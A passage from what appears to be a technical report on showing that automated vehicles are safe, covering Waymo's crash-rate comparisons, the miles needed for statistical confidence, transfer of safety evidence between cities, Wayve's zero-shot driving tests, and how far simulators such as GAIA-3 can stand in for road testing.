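Analysts can disagree by almost as much about a single city. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's human benchmark. The lower rate is based on police reports from the whole urbanised area. Waymo adds an estimate for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 to about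 1.87. The rest of the gap must come mainly from geography and differences in the years and data. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, which is 90 per cent below its benchmark but only 64 per cent below 1.87. Matching the benchmark to the roads Waymo uses is fairer, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how much of it comes from the matching.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or vehicles. Waymo points out that American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the second figure. Using the first would make an average fleet look about 75 per cent worse than human drivers.

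### How many miles without a death?

If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without one, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A developer whose cars have driven n miles without a fatal crash can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatal crash rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. To show that the rate is below some human rate r, the developer needs about 3/r miles without a fatal crash.

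Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table repeats the calculation with other baselines.

| Human baseline | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
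| US rate that RAND used in 2016 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, all roads, 2024 | 1.20 | 250 million |
| The same, less a fifth for drink-driving | about 0.94 | about 320 million |
| Great Britain, all roads, 2024 | about 0.48 | about 625 million |
| Four US urban areas without freeways, 2021–2024 | 2.2 (vehicles in fatal crashes) | 136 million |

The British figure comes from about 1,600 deaths in roughly 335 billion vehicle miles. British roads have fewer deaths per mile than American ones, so a developer needs two and a half times as many miles to show that a car matches the British rate. The last row uses human driving data from Teoh and colleagues, who count vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

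A car twice as safe as the average American driver would probably fail this test, since it would have a 22 per cent chance of completing 250 million miles without a death. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would have to be about 13 times as safe as the average driver. After one fatal crash, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the distance needed to 395 million miles. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate RAND used. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) likewise argues that proving safety will take billions of miles in a wider range of environments.

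The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Miles driven by last year's model in London count as evidence for this year's model in the tram city only if the developer can argue that the rate is unchanged.

The bound helps in judging claims of perfect records. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in both Los Angeles and the Atlanta area, meaning that it recorded none. Its 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles give an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. Its 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area give a bound of 0.35, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22, and a fleet with the human rate would have had about a 15 per cent chance of recording none over that distance. So far, only the Los Angeles result is good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human one. Waymo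 also leaves out cases for which it has not obtained a police report, so either count may later rise.

### Ways to need fewer miles

A developer can reduce the driving needed by counting lesser harms, because injuries are much more common than deaths. At Waymo's average human benchmark rates, the zero-event test takes about 14 million miles for serious-injury crashes, 1.9 million for crashes that set off an airbag and 0.8 million for crashes with any injury. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, the developer has to assume that severe crashes fall along with minor ones. Waymo's record suggests that the ratio between them can change. About 5.6 per cent of injury crashes in the human benchmark are serious, compared with about 1.6 per cent of Waymo's. This difference favours Waymo, but another system might avoid minor collisions and still fail to see pedestrians at night.

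A developer can **count near misses**, commonly by measuring *time to collision*, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 15 metres from a tram passenger and approaching at 10 metres per second would reach them in 1.5 seconds. Near misses happen often enough to measure in weeks, but the developer has to assume that a certain number of them corresponds to a crash, and that the ratio found among human drivers holds for the ADS. The ratio could differ because a computer that reacts quickly may safely leave smaller gaps, and a network that cannot recognise some kinds of pedestrian may show few near misses until one of those pedestrians is in the car's path.

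**Extrapolate from the worst near misses.** *Extreme-value methods* fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of collision. Suppose analysts keep every encounter with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds and record how far below it fell, y. For a high enough threshold, the probability that the shortfall exceeds y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail of the curve thins out. A collision is a shortfall of 1.5 seconds. If σ is 0.3 and ξ is −0.1, about one in 1,000 of these near misses would end in a collision. If ξ is 0, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the figure is one in 148, and if ξ is 0.1 it is one in 58. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish between these answers. The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process as near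 misses. That may be true of a car that brakes slightly late but not of one that does not detect the passenger at all.

**Use what the engineers already know.** *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines road miles with earlier evidence, such as the results of track tests. The assessor does not need a complete prior distribution, only a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate". The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement. If the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and the target rate is p, the worst case puts all the favourable belief at ε and all the rest just above p. After n miles without a fatal crash, the odds that the car meets the target are at least

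θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

For 95 per cent confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. With the 2024 US death rate as the target and ε a tenth of it, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident needs 69 million death-free miles instead of 250 million. One who starts at 80 per cent needs 144 million, and one who starts at 50 per cent needs 273 million, more than the original figure. The required mileage depends mostly on the initial confidence, and a team that started at 95 per cent would need no driving at all. The developer therefore has to justify the initial confidence as carefully as any other claim in the safety case.

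### Waymo's record

Only Waymo's fleet has enough published data for these comparisons. The company's newest peer-reviewed study (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Waymo has since extended the figures on its website. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes research based on more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed, but only the method has been peer-reviewed.

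By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark predicts for the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies three such crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95 per cent intervals for these reductions are roughly 79 to 85 per cent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

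Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check using an earlier, smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles, driven in the first four of these areas between 2021 and 2024. They took the crash reports that companies must file under a federal order and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving. They then read each remaining description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). The table compares their results with Waymo's for roughly matching crash types.

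| Crash type | Injury crashes: human benchmark / Waymo (Waymo, 271.3 million miles) | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection, or T-bone and angle | 404 / 15 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 / 88 | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.47) |
| Single vehicle | 72 / 2 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 93 / 7 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
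| Cyclist | 65 / 9 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 / 8 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

The independent results are based on only three crashes for cyclists and one for pedestrians, so they are compatible with either a large improvement over human drivers or a worse record. Waymo's larger sample gives much clearer results. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least and make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In the two-vehicle cases that Teoh and colleagues examined, another driver hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, and a Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

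The results also differ by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo crash rates 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

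### Objections to the comparison

How Waymo's crash rate compares with the human rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the IIHS sample before Teoh and colleagues judged which ones were reportable to police. Comparing all of these with human police reports would make Waymo's crash rate about 80 per cent higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 they considered clearly reportable would make it 88 per cent lower. They cautiously included the doubtful cases, but their test relied on descriptions written by the operators, who leave things out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to reports from all US operators. The model classed 17.9 per cent of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment as not reportable because the description did not mention the airbag. Waymo's benchmarks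 for injuries and airbags mostly avoid this problem because they rely mainly on separate fields in the reports.

A robotaxi often has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's sample of fairly severe crashes, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. This is a good reply, because crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent, and empty seats cannot explain that fall.

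Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that human drivers set too low a standard. A study of insurance claims partly answers this objection by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not independent, and some of the human drivers in the comparison may not have been sober.

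Professional drivers would be another demanding baseline. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. Waymo's published driverless miles come from other cities, so the comparison couldn't show anything about the drivers unless it carefully matched roads and crash definitions.

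Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could lose some of their benefit by adding traffic. Waymo answers that crashes would rise overall only if it increased total mileage by more than 80 per cent. This calculation is wrong. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, the fleet could drive about five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced before it caused as many injury crashes. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train journey adds some risk from the first mile. Whether robotaxis increase crashes overall therefore depends on what passengers would otherwise have done, which the crash data do not show.

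None of these objections overturns the main result, that Waymo's driverless fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary human drivers on surface streets in its cities. The figures do not cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, or snow, which is rare in those cities. They also combine many versions of the software.

### What other developers can take from it

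A crash rate depends on a fleet's sensors, software, remote staff, maintenance and choice of roads, so it applies only to that fleet. Wayve's learned driver shares none of Waymo's software, so Waymo's 271 million miles do not count towards the n in Wayve's 3/n. Those miles show that a driverless car can do much better than the average driver, but they do not show that any given one does.

Robotaxi fleets can differ in the kinds of crashes they have. Teoh and colleagues found that backing crashes made up 12 per cent of reportable driverless crashes at Cruise, the General Motors company that ended driverless operation in October 2023, and 2 per cent at Waymo. Some patterns do seem to be shared. When Jang left out the dominant operator, the remaining automated vehicles were still rarely the ones that ran into the car in front. These findings describe shares of crashes, and without mileage nobody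 can say how often Cruise's cars crashed.

There is no comparable figure for Wayve, Tesla or the Chinese fleets:

- Wayve has no published driverless crash rate, and its London rides are still supervised.
- Tesla publishes crash figures for its driver-assistance software, but these cover supervised driving too. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to release its driverless mileage voluntarily, so there is no equivalent rate for Tesla's robotaxis.
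- Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless cars in China and announce the distances they have covered. They have not published crash-by-crash data with matched human baselines that would allow outsiders to repeat Waymo's comparison.

The developer in the tram city therefore has to start its own count, and most of that count can begin only after release. Fifty cars each driving 40,000 miles a year would cover two million miles a year in total. At Waymo's average human benchmark rates, they could test for injury crashes within five months, but serious-injury crashes would take about seven years. If one in 50 of human drivers' injury crashes involved a passenger getting off a tram, the zero-event test for those crashes alone would take about 40 million miles, or 20 years. Waymo relies on its safety case for the decision to release and treats its crash statistics as a check after deployment.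 The tram city's developer would have to do the same, and base its claim about tram passengers on trials designed to make the car fail.

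## Does evidence from one driving domain count in another?

The developer has no crash record in the tram city, but it may have a long one in London. That record is good evidence, since many of the streets and most of the road users are similar in the two cities. But the developer cannot assume the car will crash at the same rate in the tram city, because the rate depends on how often the car meets each condition, and the tram city has far more snow.

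### Reweighting the London miles

The developer can treat the London record like results from an unrepresentative test suite, and weight each condition by its share in the new city. Statisticians call this *reweighting*:

risk in the new domain = Σ (share of miles in each condition there × collision rate in that condition).

Suppose the London fleet has driven 10 million miles, which the developer sorts into just three conditions.

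| Condition | London miles | Collisions | Rate per million miles | Share in London | Share in the tram city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Wet night | 990,000 | 4 | 4 | 9.9% | 20% |
| Snow | 10,000 | 0 | at most 300 | 0.1% | 20% |

The fleet had no collisions in snow, but 10,000 miles are too few to show that the car is safe in it. By the 3/n rule, the highest plausible rate is three per 10,000 miles, or 300 per million. The totals per million miles are then:

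- London: 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 4 + 0.001 × 300 = about 1.6
- Tram city: 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 300 = about 61

Snow accounts for 0.3 of London's 1.6 collisions and 60 of the tram city's 61. The totals are slightly too low to be strict upper bounds, because they use the observed rates for clear weather and wet nights. Replacing those rates with 95 per cent bounds would raise the tram city's total only to about 63.

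The figure of 61 mostly reflects how little the developer knows about snow, and the true rate could be far lower. If the car had ten collisions per million miles in snow, the tram city's rate would be 3.4, and the London fleet would have had a 90 per cent chance of recording no snow collisions. If the rate in snow were 100, the tram city's would be 21.4, and that chance would still have been 37 per cent, so London's clean record in snow is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

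The developer could leave snow out of the ODD. The remaining driving would be 75 per cent clear and 25 per cent wet night, with a rate of 1.75. If cars were still caught in snow for 0.1 per cent of their miles, the bound would rise to about 2.05.

Alternatively, the developer could collect more miles in snow, but it would need 600,000 without a collision to cut snow's contribution from 60 to 1. A fleet in London would have to drive 600 million miles to cover that many in snow. A supervised fleet driving two million miles a year in the tram city would need 18 months, although its record would partly reflect the supervisors' skill.

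### Two assumptions

Reweighting works only if the car has already driven in every condition that occurs in the new domain. In the example, it has driven no miles beside trams. Because n is zero, 3/n is undefined, and the London record sets no limit on the collision rate at tram stops. The calculation leaves trams out, so even 61 is not an upper limit on the tram city's risk.

The developer also has to assume that each condition is as dangerous in the new city as in London. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Reweighting can correct for *covariate shift*, where the same situations occur in different proportions, but not for *concept shift*, where the same situation calls for a different response. For example, the rules on turning right at a red light differ between the United States and Germany.

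Local customs and road layouts can change the risk even where the rules are the same. If drivers in the tram city rarely stop for people waiting at a crossing, a car that stops as it did in London may get hit from behind. A wet night may also be more dangerous there, because cyclists can slip on the tram rails and fall in front of the car.

A developer can make the second assumption more believable by dividing the record more finely, for example by separating wet nights on busy cycling routes from other wet nights. But this leaves fewer miles in each condition. If the 10 million London miles were spread evenly over 100 conditions, each would have 100,000 miles, and even with no collisions the upper bound for each would be 30 collisions per million miles. Some of the tram city's conditions would probably have no London miles.

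### What a written description leaves out

A developer can reweight only by conditions that somebody has written down and recorded. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) distinguishes an ODD, which may contain infinitely many situations, from its specification, a finite list of statements. In Shakeri's example, a car may drive on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Two motorways that satisfy these statements count as the same domain, even if one runs through long tunnels and the other through a forest full of deer.

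Shakeri also translates the statements into formal logic, which changes the meaning of one of them. "Where pedestrians are prohibited" becomes a condition that no pedestrian is present. But a driver who gets out of a broken-down car on such a road is a pedestrian. The automated car is then still inside its ODD under the original wording, and has to respond safely to the driver, but outside its ODD under the formal version. Two teams working from the different versions would therefore collect different evidence.

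Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that listing every conceivable object would produce an unmanageable amount of information, much of it irrelevant to safety. They start with a broad description and add detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. In their example, an engineer might add "rainfall" to the description when the real danger is water on the ground or droplets on a camera lens. If the London records behind the table's wet-night row log only rainfall, the developer cannot tell whether the four collisions came from poor grip or blurred images, and so cannot tell whether the tram city's smooth rails and different street lighting would change the rate.

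Even a detailed description of a driving domain can leave out something that affects the model's output. Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Few engineers would make street art a category of driving condition, yet its frequency could affect how often a car using such a model brakes unnecessarily. Conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as fog or rain, may not be hard for the model in the same way.

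Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find out where it works, then using the results in the safety analysis. A developer reweighting miles could then group them by how the model behaves as well as by the weather. But they are unsure how feasible the approach is, and someone would still have to translate patterns inside the network into conditions people can recognise on a street.

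### Wayve's tests in new places

Wayve took the direct approach and drove one model in 90 cities, with no detailed maps or code written for particular regions. Its test fleet had never run the AI in 62 per cent of the cities. Wayve had only sparse data from carmakers or other fleets in 47 per cent, and none in 14 per cent. It presumably had more in the remaining 39 per cent, about 35 cities. The cars drove for over 10,000 supervised hours, half of them in dense urban areas, and the conditions included mountain hairpins in Switzerland, storms in Montana and backstreets in Yokohama.

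Wayve went on to drive in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to a 2026 release posted by Zenzic. Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* adds that Wayve had no prior local data for 219 of them. If 13 of those 219 were among the first 90 cities, about half of the later cities were new to the model, so the later legs were a harder test than the first.

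Both sources call this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for each city. The training data came from more than 70 countries and could still include recordings from the city. Even a city with no recordings in the training data may look much like a neighbouring one with many.

Wayve's first American tests were zero-shot in a stricter sense, because the model had never seen traffic that drives on the right. EV Magazine reports that performance lagged at first, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after another 400. Pass rates on skills such as four-way stops and merging from short slip roads also rose as the data grew from 10 to 500 hours. In Germany, a model trained on British and American data started at three times the performance level of the first American test.

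If the 40-fold gain is counted from the first American test, and the German result uses the same measure, the model started in Germany at 3/40, or about 7.5 per cent, of the level it reached in the United States after 500 hours. The press reports do not define the measure. The German result also does not prove that variety in general helped, because the model had already been trained on American traffic, which drives on the right like German traffic, and that alone might explain the better start.

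Wayve doubled its model's performance in Japan within a month by adding local data that made up 1 per cent of the total, according to EVMagz. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) specifies that Wayve used an internal metric. Within three months, Wayve had a global model with 2 per cent Japanese data, and EVMagz reports gains of up to 275 per cent in Japan, 210 per cent in the United States, 190 per cent in Germany and 150 per cent in Britain.

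A small percentage can still be a lot of driving. Two per cent of 100,000 hours, for example, is 2,000 hours, four times what Wayve added for the United States. It is also hard to credit the Japanese recordings with the whole improvement in Japan, because performance improved in Britain too. It rose by 275 per cent in Japan, to 3.75 times its earlier level, and by 150 per cent in Britain, to 2.5 times, so the Japanese multiple was only 1.5 times the British one. Either the Japanese data helped everywhere or Wayve changed other things at the same time.

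### What supervised drives can and cannot show

These drives are good evidence that the model can handle ordinary traffic in unfamiliar places, because a model that had only memorised London would fail within minutes in Yokohama. Outsiders can check some of this themselves. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an independent engineering consultant, describes how a December morning in one of Wayve's cars turned his scepticism into "cautious optimism". But the ride did not test the model in an unfamiliar region, because Leonberg is just outside Stuttgart, where Wayve has its own data-collection fleet.

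The number of cities is itself useful evidence. Suppose the model drove acceptably in all 219 cities for which Wayve had no data. If those cities were a random sample, Wayve could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model would have obvious trouble in no more than about 1.4 per cent of similar cities. With only the first 13 cities, the limit would have been about 21 per cent. However, Wayve chose the cities rather than sampling them at random, and the claim covers only problems common enough to appear in a short visit.

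Ten thousand hours over 90 cities is an average of 111 hours in each, so a local fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would not appear in about nine visits out of ten. At an assumed average of 20 mph, the whole tour covered 200,000 miles. Even if there were no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate for the car and its supervisor together would be 15 per million miles, more than twice Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco.

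Wayve's written account of the tour does not include the number of takeovers. These counts would be useful because takeovers are frequent enough to test the reweighting argument. Suppose the London takeover rates, reweighted for the tram city's weather and roads, predict 20 takeovers in the first 200 hours there, and supervisors make 60. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The city may differ from London in some way that the reweighting leaves out, or the supervisors may be more nervous around trams. The developer can look at what happened before each takeover to find out which. If the prediction holds, it strengthens the argument for using the London record, but only for common problems.

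### Does broad training make every city safer?

Wayve's case for a single model rests partly on the claim that data from one country help in others. The company found that training on British, American and German data improved performance in all three regions more than local data alone (James, 2025, *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*). The claim is plausible, because a child running out from behind a parked van poses much the same problem in Tokyo as in London, and no single city will supply many recordings of it. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, also argues that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something unusual happens (Shirouzu, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*).

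Others in Shirouzu's report for Reuters are more cautious. Waymo also uses end-to-end AI but says it still needs rules and maps to ensure safety at scale. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's system the most advanced but finds it hard to see how the system makes decisions. WMG's Khastgir expects end-to-end models to be faster to develop and deploy but declines to call either approach safer. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks deploying driverless cars safely across the United States will take at least a decade.

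A model's average performance can also improve while it gets worse in particular situations. A model retrained on data from a country where cars rarely stop for waiting pedestrians might start to creep forward at London's zebra crossings, even as its overall score in London rises. Broad training is a good reason to expect the model to drive reasonably well at first in the tram city, but the developer still won't know which situations it handles badly there.

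Starting approval again for each new domain, on the view that a new domain makes a new system, would discard valid tests of the brakes and 9 million miles of driving in clear weather. Assessors would also spend time rereading this evidence that they could have spent on tram stops. Osborne and Hawkins provide some support for starting again, since they argue that a change to any part of a system's context requires a reassessment of the rest. But in a reassessment, assessors may conclude that an old result still stands.

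### A common core and a local supplement

A compromise is to divide the safety case into a core, which the developer writes once for each version of the software, and a supplement for each domain. Carmakers already do something similar with components under ISO 26262, which allows a supplier to develop a part against assumed requirements. The carmaker then checks that the assumptions hold in its vehicle.

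The core for the London car would contain the evidence on training, on the organisation and on driving situations found in almost every city. It would also have to list its assumptions, for example that no other road user runs on rails and that the car may stop in its lane if it cannot reach the kerb. The tram city's supplement would confirm each assumption or replace it with new evidence. The table sorts the main kinds of evidence.

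| Evidence from London | Stays valid if | New work for the tram city |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and steering tests | The car is the same and the tests covered the local cold | Braking on packed snow, if snow is in the ODD |
| Trials at bus stops and crossings | Speeds, sight lines and people's behaviour are similar | A sample of repeat trials, and full trials at tram stops |
| Collision rates by condition | Each condition carries the same risk | Local shares, and more miles in rare conditions |
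| Tests of signs and rules | The signs and rules are identical | Tram signals and rules on priority |
| Comparison of the data with the domain | Never as a whole | A new comparison, for example with OASISS |
| Tests of safe stops | The same stopping places are safe | Stops on streets with rails |

A different make of car also needs a supplement. Shakeri notes that an ODD belongs to a particular system and changes with its sensors and design. For the 12 cities and three makes of car considered earlier, each version of the software would need 16 documents (one core, three vehicle supplements and 12 city supplements) instead of 36 separate approvals. Some combinations of car and city would still need their own work. For example, a low-mounted camera might work well in London but ice over in the tram city, while one behind a heated windscreen might stay clear.

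### Tracing the effects of a change

To decide what belongs in a supplement, engineers can use *change-impact analysis*, which follows each difference between the domains through the safety case:

1. List the differences, including weather, road layout, rules, road users and customs.
2. Find every assumption and statement of context that each difference makes false or doubtful.
3. Follow the links from there to the claims and evidence that depend on them.
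4. Decide whether each piece of evidence still stands, needs an extra argument or needs replacing.
5. Repeat the search for combinations of differences. Snow may hide the rails and the markings at a tram stop, which neither the snow tests nor the tram tests would reveal on their own.

Osborne and Hawkins divide the context into the domain, the system's capabilities and its operating scenarios, which helps with the search. Trams, for example, change the domain. They create new scenarios, such as passing a tram with open doors or turning across the track, and these require new capabilities, such as reading tram signals.

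The search can also turn up evidence that seemed unrelated to trams. The London tests may show that the car reliably stops in its lane when a sensor fails. That is still true in the tram city, but the lane there may contain rails, so the test result no longer supports the claim that the stop is safe.

The effects of retraining are harder to trace. If the developer adds tram recordings and retrains the model to stop for tram passengers, weights may change throughout the network, and the new version will not be the one that drove 10 million miles in London. Ryan and McDermid warn that a retrained model may work in a substantially different set of conditions, in which case the safety measures around it must also change. They would retrain only if a gap poses a severe risk and the developer has no better way to deal with it.

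For the tram city, the developer could keep the old version and route its cars away from tram stops, but this would rule out the main streets. If it retrains instead, it has to show that the new version still drives well in London. Fifty cars would need five years to repeat the 10 million miles, so the developer needs tests it can rerun on each new version within days.

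## What can simulation show about a learned driver?

A simulator lets a developer rerun the same tests on every new version of the software, overnight and without endangering anyone. The tram city's developer could put a retrained model through thousands of simulated tram stops before any car left the depot. But the results apply to the city only if the model behaves in the simulator as it would on the street, so the developer has to test the simulator too.

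### Replaying a recording and letting the model drive

In an *open-loop test*, a tester feeds recorded sensor data to the model and compares the path it plans with the path the human driver took. The usual score is *displacement error*, the distance between the two paths. The test is cheap and easy to repeat. However, Guan and colleagues consider displacement error alone limited evidence of safe driving, because it often misses collisions, broken rules and lack of progress along the route.

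Suppose a human driver stopped two metres short of a tram passenger. One model plans to stop three metres before that point, and another plans to stop two and a half metres past it, which would hit her. The second model has the smaller error if error is measured as the distance from where the human stopped. Averaging over many clips makes such mistakes even harder to see. If a model is 0.2 metres off in 9,999 clips and drives 10 metres too far in one, its average error rises from 0.200 to 0.201 metres.

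In a *closed-loop test*, the model's steering and braking change what its sensors receive next, so the test can reveal compounding errors that a replay misses. In an intermediate kind of test, the car follows its own plan, but other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the model brakes earlier than the human did, a recorded van may drive into the back of it, and the tester has to decide whether the model made a mistake. Simulated road users who react would solve this problem, but someone has to model their reactions realistically, because a car that drives aggressively will look safe if the simulated cyclists always give way.

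### Kinds of simulator

An *object-level simulator* tracks the positions and speeds of road users. The simplest ones show the street from above in two dimensions. *MultiDrive* (2025) explains that developers have had to choose between these 2D simulators, which explore many scenarios efficiently, and detailed 3D simulators, which suit closer study of the scenarios that matter. It proposes running both kinds together. A learned driver that works from camera images needs a 3D simulator. One such simulator, CARLA, draws its streets much as a video game does, and they look cleaner and more uniform than real ones.

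*Reconstructed scenes* look more realistic. Software builds a 3D model of a street from real recordings and draws it from new viewpoints, so a tram stop in the test looks like the real one. This works best close to the recorded route. If the simulated car moves two lanes over, the software has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded.

A *generative world model* is a network that has learned from driving video to produce new video. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes an earlier version of Wayve's model, which generates matching views for several cameras in British, American and German settings. Waymo (2026) also has a world model, including a variant that can simulate longer scenes with far less computing power. Such models can produce scenes that nobody has recorded, but they follow learned patterns instead of programmed physics, so a passenger who walks behind a generated tram might never come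 out on the other side.

### How GAIA-3 alters a recorded drive

Wayve launched GAIA-3 on 2 December 2025, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve pre-trained it on ten times as much data.

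GAIA-3's "what-if" mode produces dangerous versions of ordinary drives. According to the online summary *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*, it changes the path of the car carrying the cameras and keeps everything else in the scene the same. An engineer could take a recording in which the car passed a tram at a safe distance, choose a path much closer to the tram's doors, and generate the video the cameras would have recorded along that path. The engineer could then check whether the learned driver steers away or brakes.

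Because only the car's path has changed, any difference in the driver's response must come from that change or from flaws in the generated video. However, nobody else in the scene reacts to the new path, whereas a real passenger might jump back from an approaching car and a real cyclist behind might brake.

GAIA-3 can also redraw a scene as another vehicle's cameras would record it. According to the online summary, this takes only a small sample from the new vehicle, and the sample need not show the same scenes. This would help a developer with three makes of car, although the redrawn video can't be used to test the new car's brakes. A third mode varies the appearance of a scene, which could show, for instance, whether low sun alone makes the driver miss a passenger.

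The published evidence for GAIA-3 is thin. James reports that in early studies, simulated tests closely matched real driving and the share of synthetic tests that had to be rejected fell fivefold. EVMagz describes the early tests as internal. Neither says how closely the tests matched. A fivefold fall could mean from 50 per cent to 10, or from 5 per cent to 1. The rejection rate also measures only whether tests were usable, not whether a car that passes them would pass on the road. No independent comparison of GAIA-3 with road results appears to be public.

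### How often does simulation pass what the road fails?

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same tests in it and in reality. Suppose the developer stages 500 tests on a track, with dummies as tram passengers, and simulates each one using the same version of the driving software.

| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 460 | 8 | 468 |
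| Failed in simulation | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The two results agree in 472 of the 500 tests, or 94.4 per cent. A useless simulator that passed every test would agree in 480, or 96 per cent. The *false-pass rate*, the share of track failures that the simulator passes, is more informative. The car failed 20 tests on the track and the simulator passed eight of them, a rate of 40 per cent. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent.

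The totals are misleading too. The car failed 6.4 per cent of tests in simulation and 4 per cent on the track, so a developer who compared the two would think the simulator overstated the risk.

More simulation can't fix this. Judging by the table, if a new version of the software passed every simulated test, it would probably still fail about 1.7 per cent of those tests (8 in 468) on the track. Running a million more simulated tests would measure the simulated pass rate more precisely but wouldn't reduce that 1.7 per cent. This estimate also assumes that the simulator's errors affect the new version in the same way. They may not, because engineers who tune a model against a simulator can improve its driving at simulated tram stops without improving it at real ones. The developer should therefore repeat some paired tests for each version and add new ones.

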